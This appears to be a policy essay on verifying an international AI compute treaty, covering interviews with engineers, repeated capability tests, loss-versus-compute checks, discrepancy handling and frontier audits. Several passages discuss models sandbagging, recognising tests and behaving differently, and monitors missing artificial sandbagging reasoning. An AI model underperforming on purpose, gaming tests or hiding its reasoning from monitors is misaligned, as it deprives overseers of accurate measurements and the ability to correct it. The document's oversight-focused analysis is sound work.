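A developer can also choose which results to report. Suppose chance moves a test score up or down by about 5 points, which is typical for a test of 100 tasks. A developer that ran the test ten times and reported the lowest score would, on average, understate the model's ability by nearly 8 points. Evaluation logs should list every attempt, with the model version, date and settings. A developer could delete the entries for the other nine runs, but it would then have to explain the chip-hours those runs used, and the engineer who ran the tests might remember the repeated runs.

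Internal use matters because test scores can also overstate ability. METR reports in its *Notes* that the people who maintain software projects would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed a popular programming test. An engineer who has stopped checking the model's work line by line has probably found it more reliable than its predecessor, whatever the scores show.

### Repeating a test

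If staff remember a stronger result than the company declared, inspectors can repeat the test. Scher and Thiergart identify three difficulties. Inspectors have to be sure they are testing the right model, both sides have to protect their secrets, and the test has to measure what it is supposed to.

It can be hard for inspectors to get the right version of a model. METR received an early version of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on November 4 and another on November 7, and learned on November 11 that the second was final. The next day it learned that a bug might have affected that version and that it should ideally rerun its tests. Nobody was trying to deceive METR, but a dishonest developer could easily use the same kind of confusion to conceal deception. Under an agreement, the company should therefore give inspectors a hash of the model when it submits the results. Inspectors could later use the hash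 to confirm that they were testing the same file, and to compare it with the version that customers or staff use.

Scher and Thiergart suggest protecting secrets by running the test in a secure part of a chip that accepts only code both sides have approved. Current chips may not withstand attacks by a determined government, so inspectors might need a trusted cluster instead.

Inspectors also have to allow for chance. Suppose an engineer says the model solved 60 of 100 tasks in March, but the company's declared test in April shows 48 of 100. If each test drew its tasks at random from a large pool and the model hadn't changed, chance alone would produce a gap this large about 9 percent of the time. With 400 tasks in each test and the same percentages, chance would produce such a gap less than once in a thousand times. The inspectors should use many more tasks the second time.

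A model may also behave differently when it recognizes a test. METR's Notes include a November 2026 study in which AI agents examined 19 tests of models' values and intentions and 36 of their abilities. Recent models were increasingly good at telling the two kinds apart, often because the surroundings looked fake. Inspectors could make a test harder to recognize by mixing its tasks with real requests that staff have given the model.

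Reading a model's written reasoning can help detect sandbagging, but only to some extent. METR examined 81 transcripts from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and found no sign that the model had considered underperforming. In an earlier test, METR's automatic monitor had caught 79 percent of artificial examples of such reasoning, so it could have missed some in these transcripts. Since then, the abilities most relevant to AI research have been getting harder to measure, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

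### Comparing loss with compute

A more indirect check compares a model's loss with the loss its declared compute should have produced. With a fixed training method, loss falls along a fairly smooth curve as compute increases. Researchers call this a scaling law. Suppose that for the company's known method the curve is:

loss = 1.7 + 0.3 × 0.9^d

Here d is the number of times the compute doubles, starting from 5 × 10^23 FLOP. The March run should end with a loss of 2.0. If the inspectors measure 1.97, then d is 1, and the model looks as if it took 10^24 FLOP, twice the declared amount. A loss well above 2.0 would also be suspicious, because the company might have used some of the declared chip-hours for something else.

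This comparison cannot distinguish better methods from hidden compute. A method twice as efficient would also produce a loss of 1.97. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, as the MIRI draft assumes, ordinary progress would double efficiency in less than eight months.

OpenAI's figures show how badly the comparison could mislead inspectors. In November 2026 the company published the loss for 13 models trained since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. An inspector who had fitted a curve to the earlier models and knew nothing else might have suspected an enormous hidden data center.

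Some explanations don't require secret chips. In *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, gw (2026) writes that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pre-training for two years. A new model in about March then combined two years of research, and the company could quickly apply more of the compute it already had. This is one outsider's interpretation, but it fits public statements.

AI systems that help with research can also speed up progress without a matching increase in compute. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) discusses METR's assessment of Anthropic, where progress roughly doubled in speed while training compute grew no faster than before. METR guessed that AI was the main cause, though the published assessment omits some details. Inspectors who treated faster progress as evidence of hidden compute would have suspected Anthropic of a violation, even though METR's assessment offers a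 simpler explanation for the speedup.

Small test runs only partly solve the problem. Inspectors could ask a company to train several small models with its new method and extrapolate the results to the size of the declared run. But Davidson (2026) notes in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that some methods help much more in large runs than in small ones. In his hypothetical example, a method makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 FLOP and 4 times as efficient at 10^25. Inspectors who relied on the small runs would conclude that the large run had used about 3.6 times its declared compute.

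The comparison can also miss a real increase in ability, because pre-training loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general measure of capability. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that loss also changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. Yet *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (Epoch AI, 2026) examined four measures of ability and found strong evidence in three of them of faster progress, driven by models trained to reason step by step.

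Inspectors may still end up having to measure loss. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that developers adopt common limits based partly on loss, and cross each one only after they can better understand and monitor their models. Anthropic's chief science officer responded by publishing his company's loss curve. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but lists three drawbacks to basing a limit on it. According to Lorica's summary of the response, Anthropic is concerned that developers under a limit on pre-training would put more effort into reinforcement learning or use the time to find better training methods.

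If an agreement included such a limit, inspectors would need text that the developer couldn't have trained on. They would also have to compare losses per byte, since models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose one model has a loss of 2.0 per token and its tokens average four bytes, while another has a loss of 2.3 and its tokens average five. Per byte, the losses are 0.50 and 0.46, so the second model is better at predicting the text even though its loss per token is higher.

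An unexpectedly low loss justifies asking questions but is poor evidence of a violation. Inspectors could ask the engineers whether most of the improvement came from data, the training method or more chips. The engineers could answer without describing the method. If they credit the method, the code history should show a major change at about the right time. If they credit more chips, the inspectors can look for the extra chip-hours in the accounts.

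### What developers already tell evaluators

Outside evaluators already ask developers for assurances about matters they can't test themselves. When METR evaluated GPT-5 before its release in August 2025, it sent OpenAI a new "assurance checklist". METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) states that the answers made METR more confident that its measurements weren't misleading. METR used a similar checklist three months later for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and received answers to the most critical parts within five days.

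For the later model, OpenAI stated that it had not artificially suppressed the relevant abilities or directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning. It said that it knew of no evidence contradicting METR's main results, and that it had shared any tools or techniques known to improve performance drastically. It also said that it didn't rely on the model for critical safety work, and didn't let it perform security-critical functions without some human oversight. These assurances cover much of what an inspector would want to know about test results, and a treaty could turn them into questions for individual employees.

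| OpenAI's assurance | Question for an employee | Evidence to check |
|---|---|---|
| It didn't suppress relevant abilities | Did any training aim to lower a score on the agreed tests? | Tests of the checkpoints before and after that training |
| It didn't train the model to hide its reasoning | Did the grading program ever score the model's written reasoning? | The grading program's code |
| It shared the best techniques | What is the best result anyone got with this version, and with which tools? | Evaluation logs |
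| It knew of no contrary evidence | Whom did the company ask before it gave this answer? | Those people's own answers |

The last question matters because a company can truthfully say it knows of no results that contradict its declared ones if nobody asked the employees who saw them. Inspectors could pick several members of the testing team at random and ask each one separately whether they had seen such a result.

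METR's arrangement was much weaker than a treaty inspection. METR assumed that OpenAI's assurances were true and did not verify them. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the report and could have blocked conclusions that depended on confidential information, although METR did not change its conclusions after their review. METR warned against treating the exercise as robust formal oversight. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* adds that METR takes no payment for this work, but that developers give it free access to their models. The cooperation has continued, with a joint evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. METR's *November 2025 Progress Report* (2025) set out a plan to assess whole companies regularly, based partly on information requested from them.

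The report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max specifies no penalty for a false assurance. METR could publish a correction and trust the company less next time, but confidentiality terms might limit what METR could reveal. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, prohibits developers of the most advanced models from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but it isn't clear that this would cover a private answer about how a company ran its tests.

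An agreement could treat a knowingly false assurance as a violation even if inspectors never prove what the company was hiding. Baker and colleagues mention a similar rule for states that refuse to cooperate with verification. A named manager should sign each assurance, list the staff consulted, and correct it promptly if they learn it was wrong. This would give companies a reason to ask their own engineers difficult questions before inspectors do.

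## When answers and records disagree

If engineers remember their work as accurately as volunteers remember events in experiments on cognitive interviews, 30 honest engineers who each give 40 details will get about 180 of the 1,200 wrong. Inspectors therefore need a procedure that resolves most discrepancies within a few days, so that they have time to investigate the small number that matter.

### From discrepancy to finding

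A workable procedure would try the cheapest explanations first and move on to more intrusive steps only if those fail. Here it is for the March run, with invented deadlines:

| Step | Latest day | What inspectors would do |
|---|---|---|
| Check definitions and units | 1 | Compare what "from scratch" means in the declaration, in the glossary and to the engineer's team |
| Ask the same person again | 3 | Ask the engineer which older model she meant and which project used it |
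| Ask someone in another role | 3 | Ask a cluster manager what the first job loaded, without mentioning her answer |
| Request a further record | 7 | Obtain the first checkpoint and measure its loss |
| Visit the site | 10 | Look for the older model in storage and repeat the first part of the run |
| Report | 14 | State what they checked, what they found and what remains unexplained |

The deadlines shouldn't be much longer than this. A thousand H100 chips can perform 10^24 FLOP in 29 days, so a company could finish a forbidden run while the two sides were still exchanging letters.

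An answer and a record can appear to disagree only because they use different units. The company declares 360,000 chip-hours for the March run, but suppose its job records total 45,000 hours. If the records count server-hours and each server holds eight chips, the figures agree. Time zones can also make dates appear to conflict. If a run restarts in California at 8 p.m. on the first Sunday of March, a log that uses universal time, as many do, will show 4 a.m. on Monday.

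Inspectors should carry out the second and third steps on the same day, before the two people can compare notes. The other person should also have learned the fact in a different way. For example, a cluster manager who copied the file provides much stronger corroboration than a researcher who heard about the older model at the same meeting as the engineer.

When inspectors request another record, they should prefer one whose hash they already hold, because the company can't have altered it since the question came up. They should also ask what else would be true if the company's explanation were correct. If the engineer now says she was thinking of another project, which adapted last year's model in February, the chip log for February should contain that job. If an explanation implies nothing that inspectors can check, they should treat the discrepancy as unresolved.

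The report needs a category for discrepancies that remain unexplained. Without one, inspectors would have to choose between accepting a weak explanation and making an accusation they can't support.

### Innocent causes

| Innocent cause | What inspectors would expect to find | What would suggest concealment |
|---|---|---|
| Poor memory | Mistakes in both directions, including on harmless subjects | Mistakes that all favor the company or surround one event |
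| Different counting rules | One conversion closes the gap in every month | The conversion works only for the month in question |
| Missing logs | A fault that also destroyed harmless records, and a repair ticket from that week | Only the important hours are missing |
| Secrecy unrelated to the agreement | The company offers another way to check the point | The company refuses every alternative |

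If honest mistakes were equally likely to help or harm the company, ten in a row would all help it about one time in a thousand. This test is rough because colleagues can honestly share the same wrong belief about their project.

A careful violator would delete logs from a few harmless weeks along with those from the incriminating one. Inspectors should therefore use someone else's records, such as the electricity supplier's, to find out what the chips were doing during the missing weeks.

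A company may refuse to describe a project because it serves the military or because a competitor would like to know about it. Inspectors usually don't need the description, because they can ask the company to show, on a cluster that both sides trust, that the job stayed below the agreement's limits. A company whose secret is unrelated to the agreement has good reason to agree, though it may first need time to persuade its customer.

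### How much a discrepancy proves

An unexplained discrepancy should raise inspectors' suspicions, but often by less than they expect. The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that 5 percent of companies in a similar position are violating the agreement, and that a discrepancy appears in 60 percent of violations and 10 percent of compliant cases. Among 1,000 companies, 30 of the 50 violators and 95 of the 950 compliant companies would have one:

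P(violation) = 30 ÷ (30 + 95) = 0.24

The estimate has risen from 5 to 24 percent, but three out of four companies with a discrepancy are still innocent. If a second, independent discrepancy appears at the same rates, it affects 18 of the 30 violators and about 9.5 of the 95 others:

P(violation) = 18 ÷ (18 + 9.5) = 0.65

Two discrepancies are independent if a compliant company that has one is no more likely than other compliant companies to have the other, and the same is true among violators. Discrepancies from the same office or the same log are not independent, because one innocent mistake could cause both.

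| Source of the second discrepancy | Chance of it in a violation, given the first | Chance of it in a compliant case, given the first | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The electricity supplier's meter | 60% | 10% | 65% |
| A colleague in the same office | 80% | 50% | 34% |
| A summary made from the same log | 95% | 90% | 25% |

The summary made from the same log hardly changes the estimated probability of a violation. Inspectors who treated the summary as independent evidence would think a violation was more likely than not, when the true probability was one in four.

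The conclusion also depends on how likely a government thought a violation was before the inspection. A rival government that started at 20 percent would reach 60 percent after a single discrepancy. Two governments could therefore disagree about what to do even if they agreed on every fact.

Interviews without discrepancies are also weaker evidence of compliance than they seem. In the earlier GPT-4 example, 30 random interviews had only a 27 percent chance of exposing a violation that ten people knew about, so 73 percent of violators would pass. Even if every compliant company passed, a clean result would lower the estimated probability of a violation only from 5 to 3.7 percent. If the violator had taught everyone the same story, interviewing all 287 people would lower it to about 3.6 percent.

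Because honest people make mistakes, 30 accounts that match in every detail are more likely to be rehearsed than accurate. Inspectors should therefore report how many discrepancies they found, how they resolved them, and how many remain.

### Acting on ambiguous findings

In an appendix, Baker and colleagues set out five responses to evidence that is suggestive but inconclusive, from mildest to most severe:

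1. Inspectors ask for clarification. Studies of arms control recommend a permanent commission of experts from both sides for this purpose.
2. They investigate the suspicious company, site or team more closely, for example by drawing more interviewees or repeating more of a training run.
3. They use more intrusive methods than the agreement normally allows. A test that usually reports only pass or fail could report more, and inspectors could eventually read the code themselves.
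4. They demand that the state switch off some or all of its AI clusters during the investigation.
5. The other parties impose part of a penalty, or impose it with some probability, so that a state can't assemble a large violation from many small ambiguous ones.

The six-step procedure covers the first two of these responses. A closer investigation also takes the company time and money, which gives honest companies a reason to keep good records. The third response gives up some of the confidentiality that led the state to accept inspections. A pass or fail result reveals a single bit, but a few kilobytes of output could be enough to leak a training method.

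A ten-day pause that switched off the example site's 16,384 chips would cost about $7.9 million, not counting lost customers, at the price of $2 per chip-hour that Baker and colleagues use in another calculation. If inspectors demanded a pause after every unexplained discrepancy, three-quarters of the pauses in the invented example would affect innocent companies.

The IAEA relies heavily on comparing sources. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, describes three: what the state reports, what the agency's own inspections find, and everything else, including news reports and information from other states. The agency compares them and draws a conclusion about each state roughly once a year.

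When a question about a plant's nuclear material remains unresolved, the IAEA often has the plant's whole inventory re-established. Baker and colleagues, citing an agency document, note that this is slow and costly. AI inspectors could similarly count every chip at a site and rebuild the accounts for the period from meters and job records. But a recount can't show what the chips computed last month. Conclusions reached only once a year would also come too late, since 1,000 chips could complete a dozen runs of 10^24 FLOP in that time.

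### Who decides and who is told

In the nuclear system, inspectors report what they find, and the IAEA's Board of Governors, which consists of member states, decides whether a state has broken its agreement. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) sketches a similar division of roles for an agreement between the United States and China. A jointly run technical secretariat would compare records of chip use with chip inventories and request access when something looked wrong. The two governments would agree beforehand on what counts as a significant breach and what its consequences would be. This is sensible because each government will want the definition that suits its case once a discrepancy has appeared.

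A joint body can easily deadlock, especially if the two governments started with different estimates of each other's honesty. The agreement could let either side start minor steps alone but require wider approval for pauses and penalties. Baker and colleagues also suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement, to prevent abuse, but an accused state could then veto its own penalty. Members from third countries could break the tie, though I doubt that Washington or Beijing would accept being outvoted about its most valuable technology. The last resort would probably be the other side's right to suspend its own obligations.

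Other states need enough information to judge the outcome, but not the company's secrets. An Illinois law on the largest AI developers offers one solution for audit reports. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, the developer keeps the full report, sends a redacted copy to the Illinois authorities, and publishes a redacted copy with a summary.

An agreement between states would have to distribute the versions of the report differently, because a company that received the full report could use it to identify the employees who gave inspectors information. The inspectors should keep the full report. The inspected state could receive the discrepancy and the disputed records without names, and the other parties could receive the dates, the amount of computing as a range, the steps taken and the result.

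Inspectors should base their report on records wherever possible, even if a person led them to those records. If an engineer's remark leads them to a checkpoint that contains last year's model, the checkpoint is enough evidence. If no record supports her, the accused state can fairly object that it has no way to answer an anonymous accusation. A small panel could hear her in private, but unsupported testimony should lead to further inspection rather than a penalty. Some tips will also be false, particularly if the agreement pays for them. Baker and colleagues would reward only tips that someone can independently confirm.

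### The dispute over false alarms

Governments have argued about this kind of uncertainty before. Daley recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Seismologists couldn't always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, and each number reflected how much uncertainty a government was prepared to accept rather than a technical calculation. The treaty signed that year did not cover underground tests.

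With the invented rates from the earlier example, two possible rules for AI inspections would perform as follows:

| Rule | Violators caught, out of 50 | Compliant companies accused, out of 950 |
|---|---|---|
| Act on any unexplained discrepancy | 30 | 95 |
| Act only on two independent discrepancies | 18 | About 10 |

Supporters of a strict rule can point out that the lenient one misses 32 of the 50 violators. The lenient rule also rewards delay, because a company that answers slowly can finish its run before a second discrepancy appears. Supporters of a lenient rule can reply that the strict one produces three false accusations for every violator it catches. Governments would soon stop believing the accusations, and honest states might leave the agreement.

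Some honest companies would fail a strict rule only because their training is less efficient than the compute accounting assumes. Baker and colleagues suggest basing the assumption on the best efficiency that companies achieve in practice. Inspectors could also help a less efficient company reach that level. One state would then be improving its rival's technology, but the company could pay for the help out of the money it saves.

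In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda (2026) and co-author James McKeon warn against designing verification around the worst case, though they accept that governments can't ignore worst cases when the stakes are high. Both have experience of nuclear weapons policy, and they think the main obstacles to nuclear verification have been political rather than technical.

A simple formula shows why better sensors wouldn't end the dispute. Let M be the harm from missing a violation and F the harm from punishing an innocent party. Punishment does more good than harm if:

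P(violation) > F ÷ (F + M)

A government that considers a missed violation four times as harmful as a false accusation would act once the probability of a violation exceeds 20 percent, so one discrepancy, which puts the probability at 24 percent, is enough. A government that considers a false accusation four times as harmful would wait for 80 percent, and even two independent discrepancies only raise the probability to 65 percent. Checking chip logs can't resolve this disagreement, because it is about how harmful each mistake would be.

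The best compromise is to require stronger evidence for more serious responses. One unexplained discrepancy should justify further questions, requests for records and a site visit, which do an honest company little harm. A pause should require a second discrepancy from an independent source, and a penalty should require a record or physical evidence. To discourage delay, a missed deadline should automatically move the case to the next step, up to and including a site visit, but it should not count as proof of anything.

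### Mock inspections

The rates of 60 and 10 percent and the 5 percent starting point are invented. Negotiators could estimate the two rates by holding mock inspections. An organizer would recruit AI teams, have some of them break an agreed rule, and send in inspectors who didn't know which ones. A team might start a small run from an undeclared model or hide an extra job among its experiments. The people involved would agree on a cover story and earn a bonus if it held. The other teams would follow the rules and make honest mistakes.

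To find out what interviews add, the organizer could give one group of inspectors only records, a second only interviews, and a third both. If the third group caught no more violations than the first, the interviews would have added nothing, except perhaps false alarms. Other trials could compare coached and uncoached teams, or test whether the six steps clear up honest mistakes by the steps' deadlines.

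Such an experiment would need many cases. Suppose inspectors caught 12 of 20 planted violations and raised false alarms about 2 of 20 compliant teams. These results match the invented rates, but the 95 percent confidence intervals are very wide:

| Number of cases | Plausible detection rate | Plausible false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 violations and 20 compliant teams | 36–81% | 1–32% |
| 200 violations and 200 compliant teams, with the same proportions | 53–67% | 6–15% |

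Results from volunteers would probably overstate how well inspectors can detect lies. A volunteer who lies for a bonus has less at stake than an engineer whose government has threatened her family, and a state would spend longer preparing its story. Mock inspections also can't show how often real states cheat. But if inspectors failed to catch volunteers lying, there would be little reason to expect them to catch a state.

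In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union tested verification methods together in two Joint Verification Experiments, measuring nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. For AI, Baker and colleagues recommend pilot programs and competitions in which participants try to defeat proposed verification methods. Researchers don't appear to have published a mock inspection of an AI developer with planted violations, though a government or company could have held one privately.

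### What company audits could show

Outside reviewers already interview staff at AI companies, with the companies' consent. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines four levels of audit by how much confidence each justifies.

| Level | Whom auditors interview | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Key staff, about who is responsible for what | Any deliberate concealment |
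| 2: moderate | Staff in safety, security, policy and product teams, about how decisions are really made | Undisclosed training runs and sophisticated fraud |
| 3: high | Anyone relevant | Tampering with the monitoring system, or collusion among several parties |
| 4: very high | Staff at short notice, by several independent teams | Entirely new methods of evasion |

Brundage and colleagues call the fourth level "treaty-grade" and think it may be necessary for verifying cooperation between the United States and China. At that level, specialists would also attack the verification methods to find weaknesses. Brundage and colleagues consider such audits infeasible today and possible by late 2027 at the earliest, if investment begins soon. They estimate, with great uncertainty, that a first-level audit costs roughly $300,000 to $600,000. The two highest levels could cost several million dollars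 a year, and they recommend that leading companies pilot both of these levels early.

METR's 2025 review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk has been counted among the first audits at the lowest level. METR used internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. Its questions led Anthropic to notice that people inside the company had misunderstood how its training might make models' written reasoning harder to monitor. An inspector who found the same confusion in a treaty declaration might have suspected a lie. This is only one case, but it shows that follow-up questions can uncover honest mistakes a company hasn't noticed.

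Reviewers have also publicly criticized a company's claims. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR more direct access to non-public information and more editorial independence for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) than in earlier evaluations. METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026.

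The next trials could come from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six companies signed in September 2026. Under the accord, an outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether a company's internal safety controls work (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies have agreed to hire auditors by December 31, but *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that no date is set for finishing the audits.

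Although these auditors won't check chip-hours against treaty limits, they could collect useful data by recording every disagreement between an employee's answer and a document, how it was eventually explained, and how long that took. This would give negotiators a first estimate of how often discrepancies appear at companies with no treaty to violate. Auditors would have to talk to staff to collect this data. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) warns that audits without interviews, walkthroughs and incident records can't test whether controls work in practice.

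Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that the accord doesn't define who may audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. She runs a company that sells AI audits, so she has an interest in stricter qualifications, but she is right about the gap. An auditor who wants next year's contract has a reason to accept a weak explanation.

The Illinois law will require large developers to have annual audits from 2028. Developers must give auditors all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Auditors may have to negotiate to interview staff. The audit report must describe whether the developer complied and assess its internal controls in detail, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026).

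None of these audits can measure how many violations the auditors miss, because nobody knows the true number. A company could partly solve this by planting a few errors in copies of its records before the auditors arrive. It could give a sealed list of the errors to the independent board committee that the accord already requires, and the committee could open the list after the auditors had reported.
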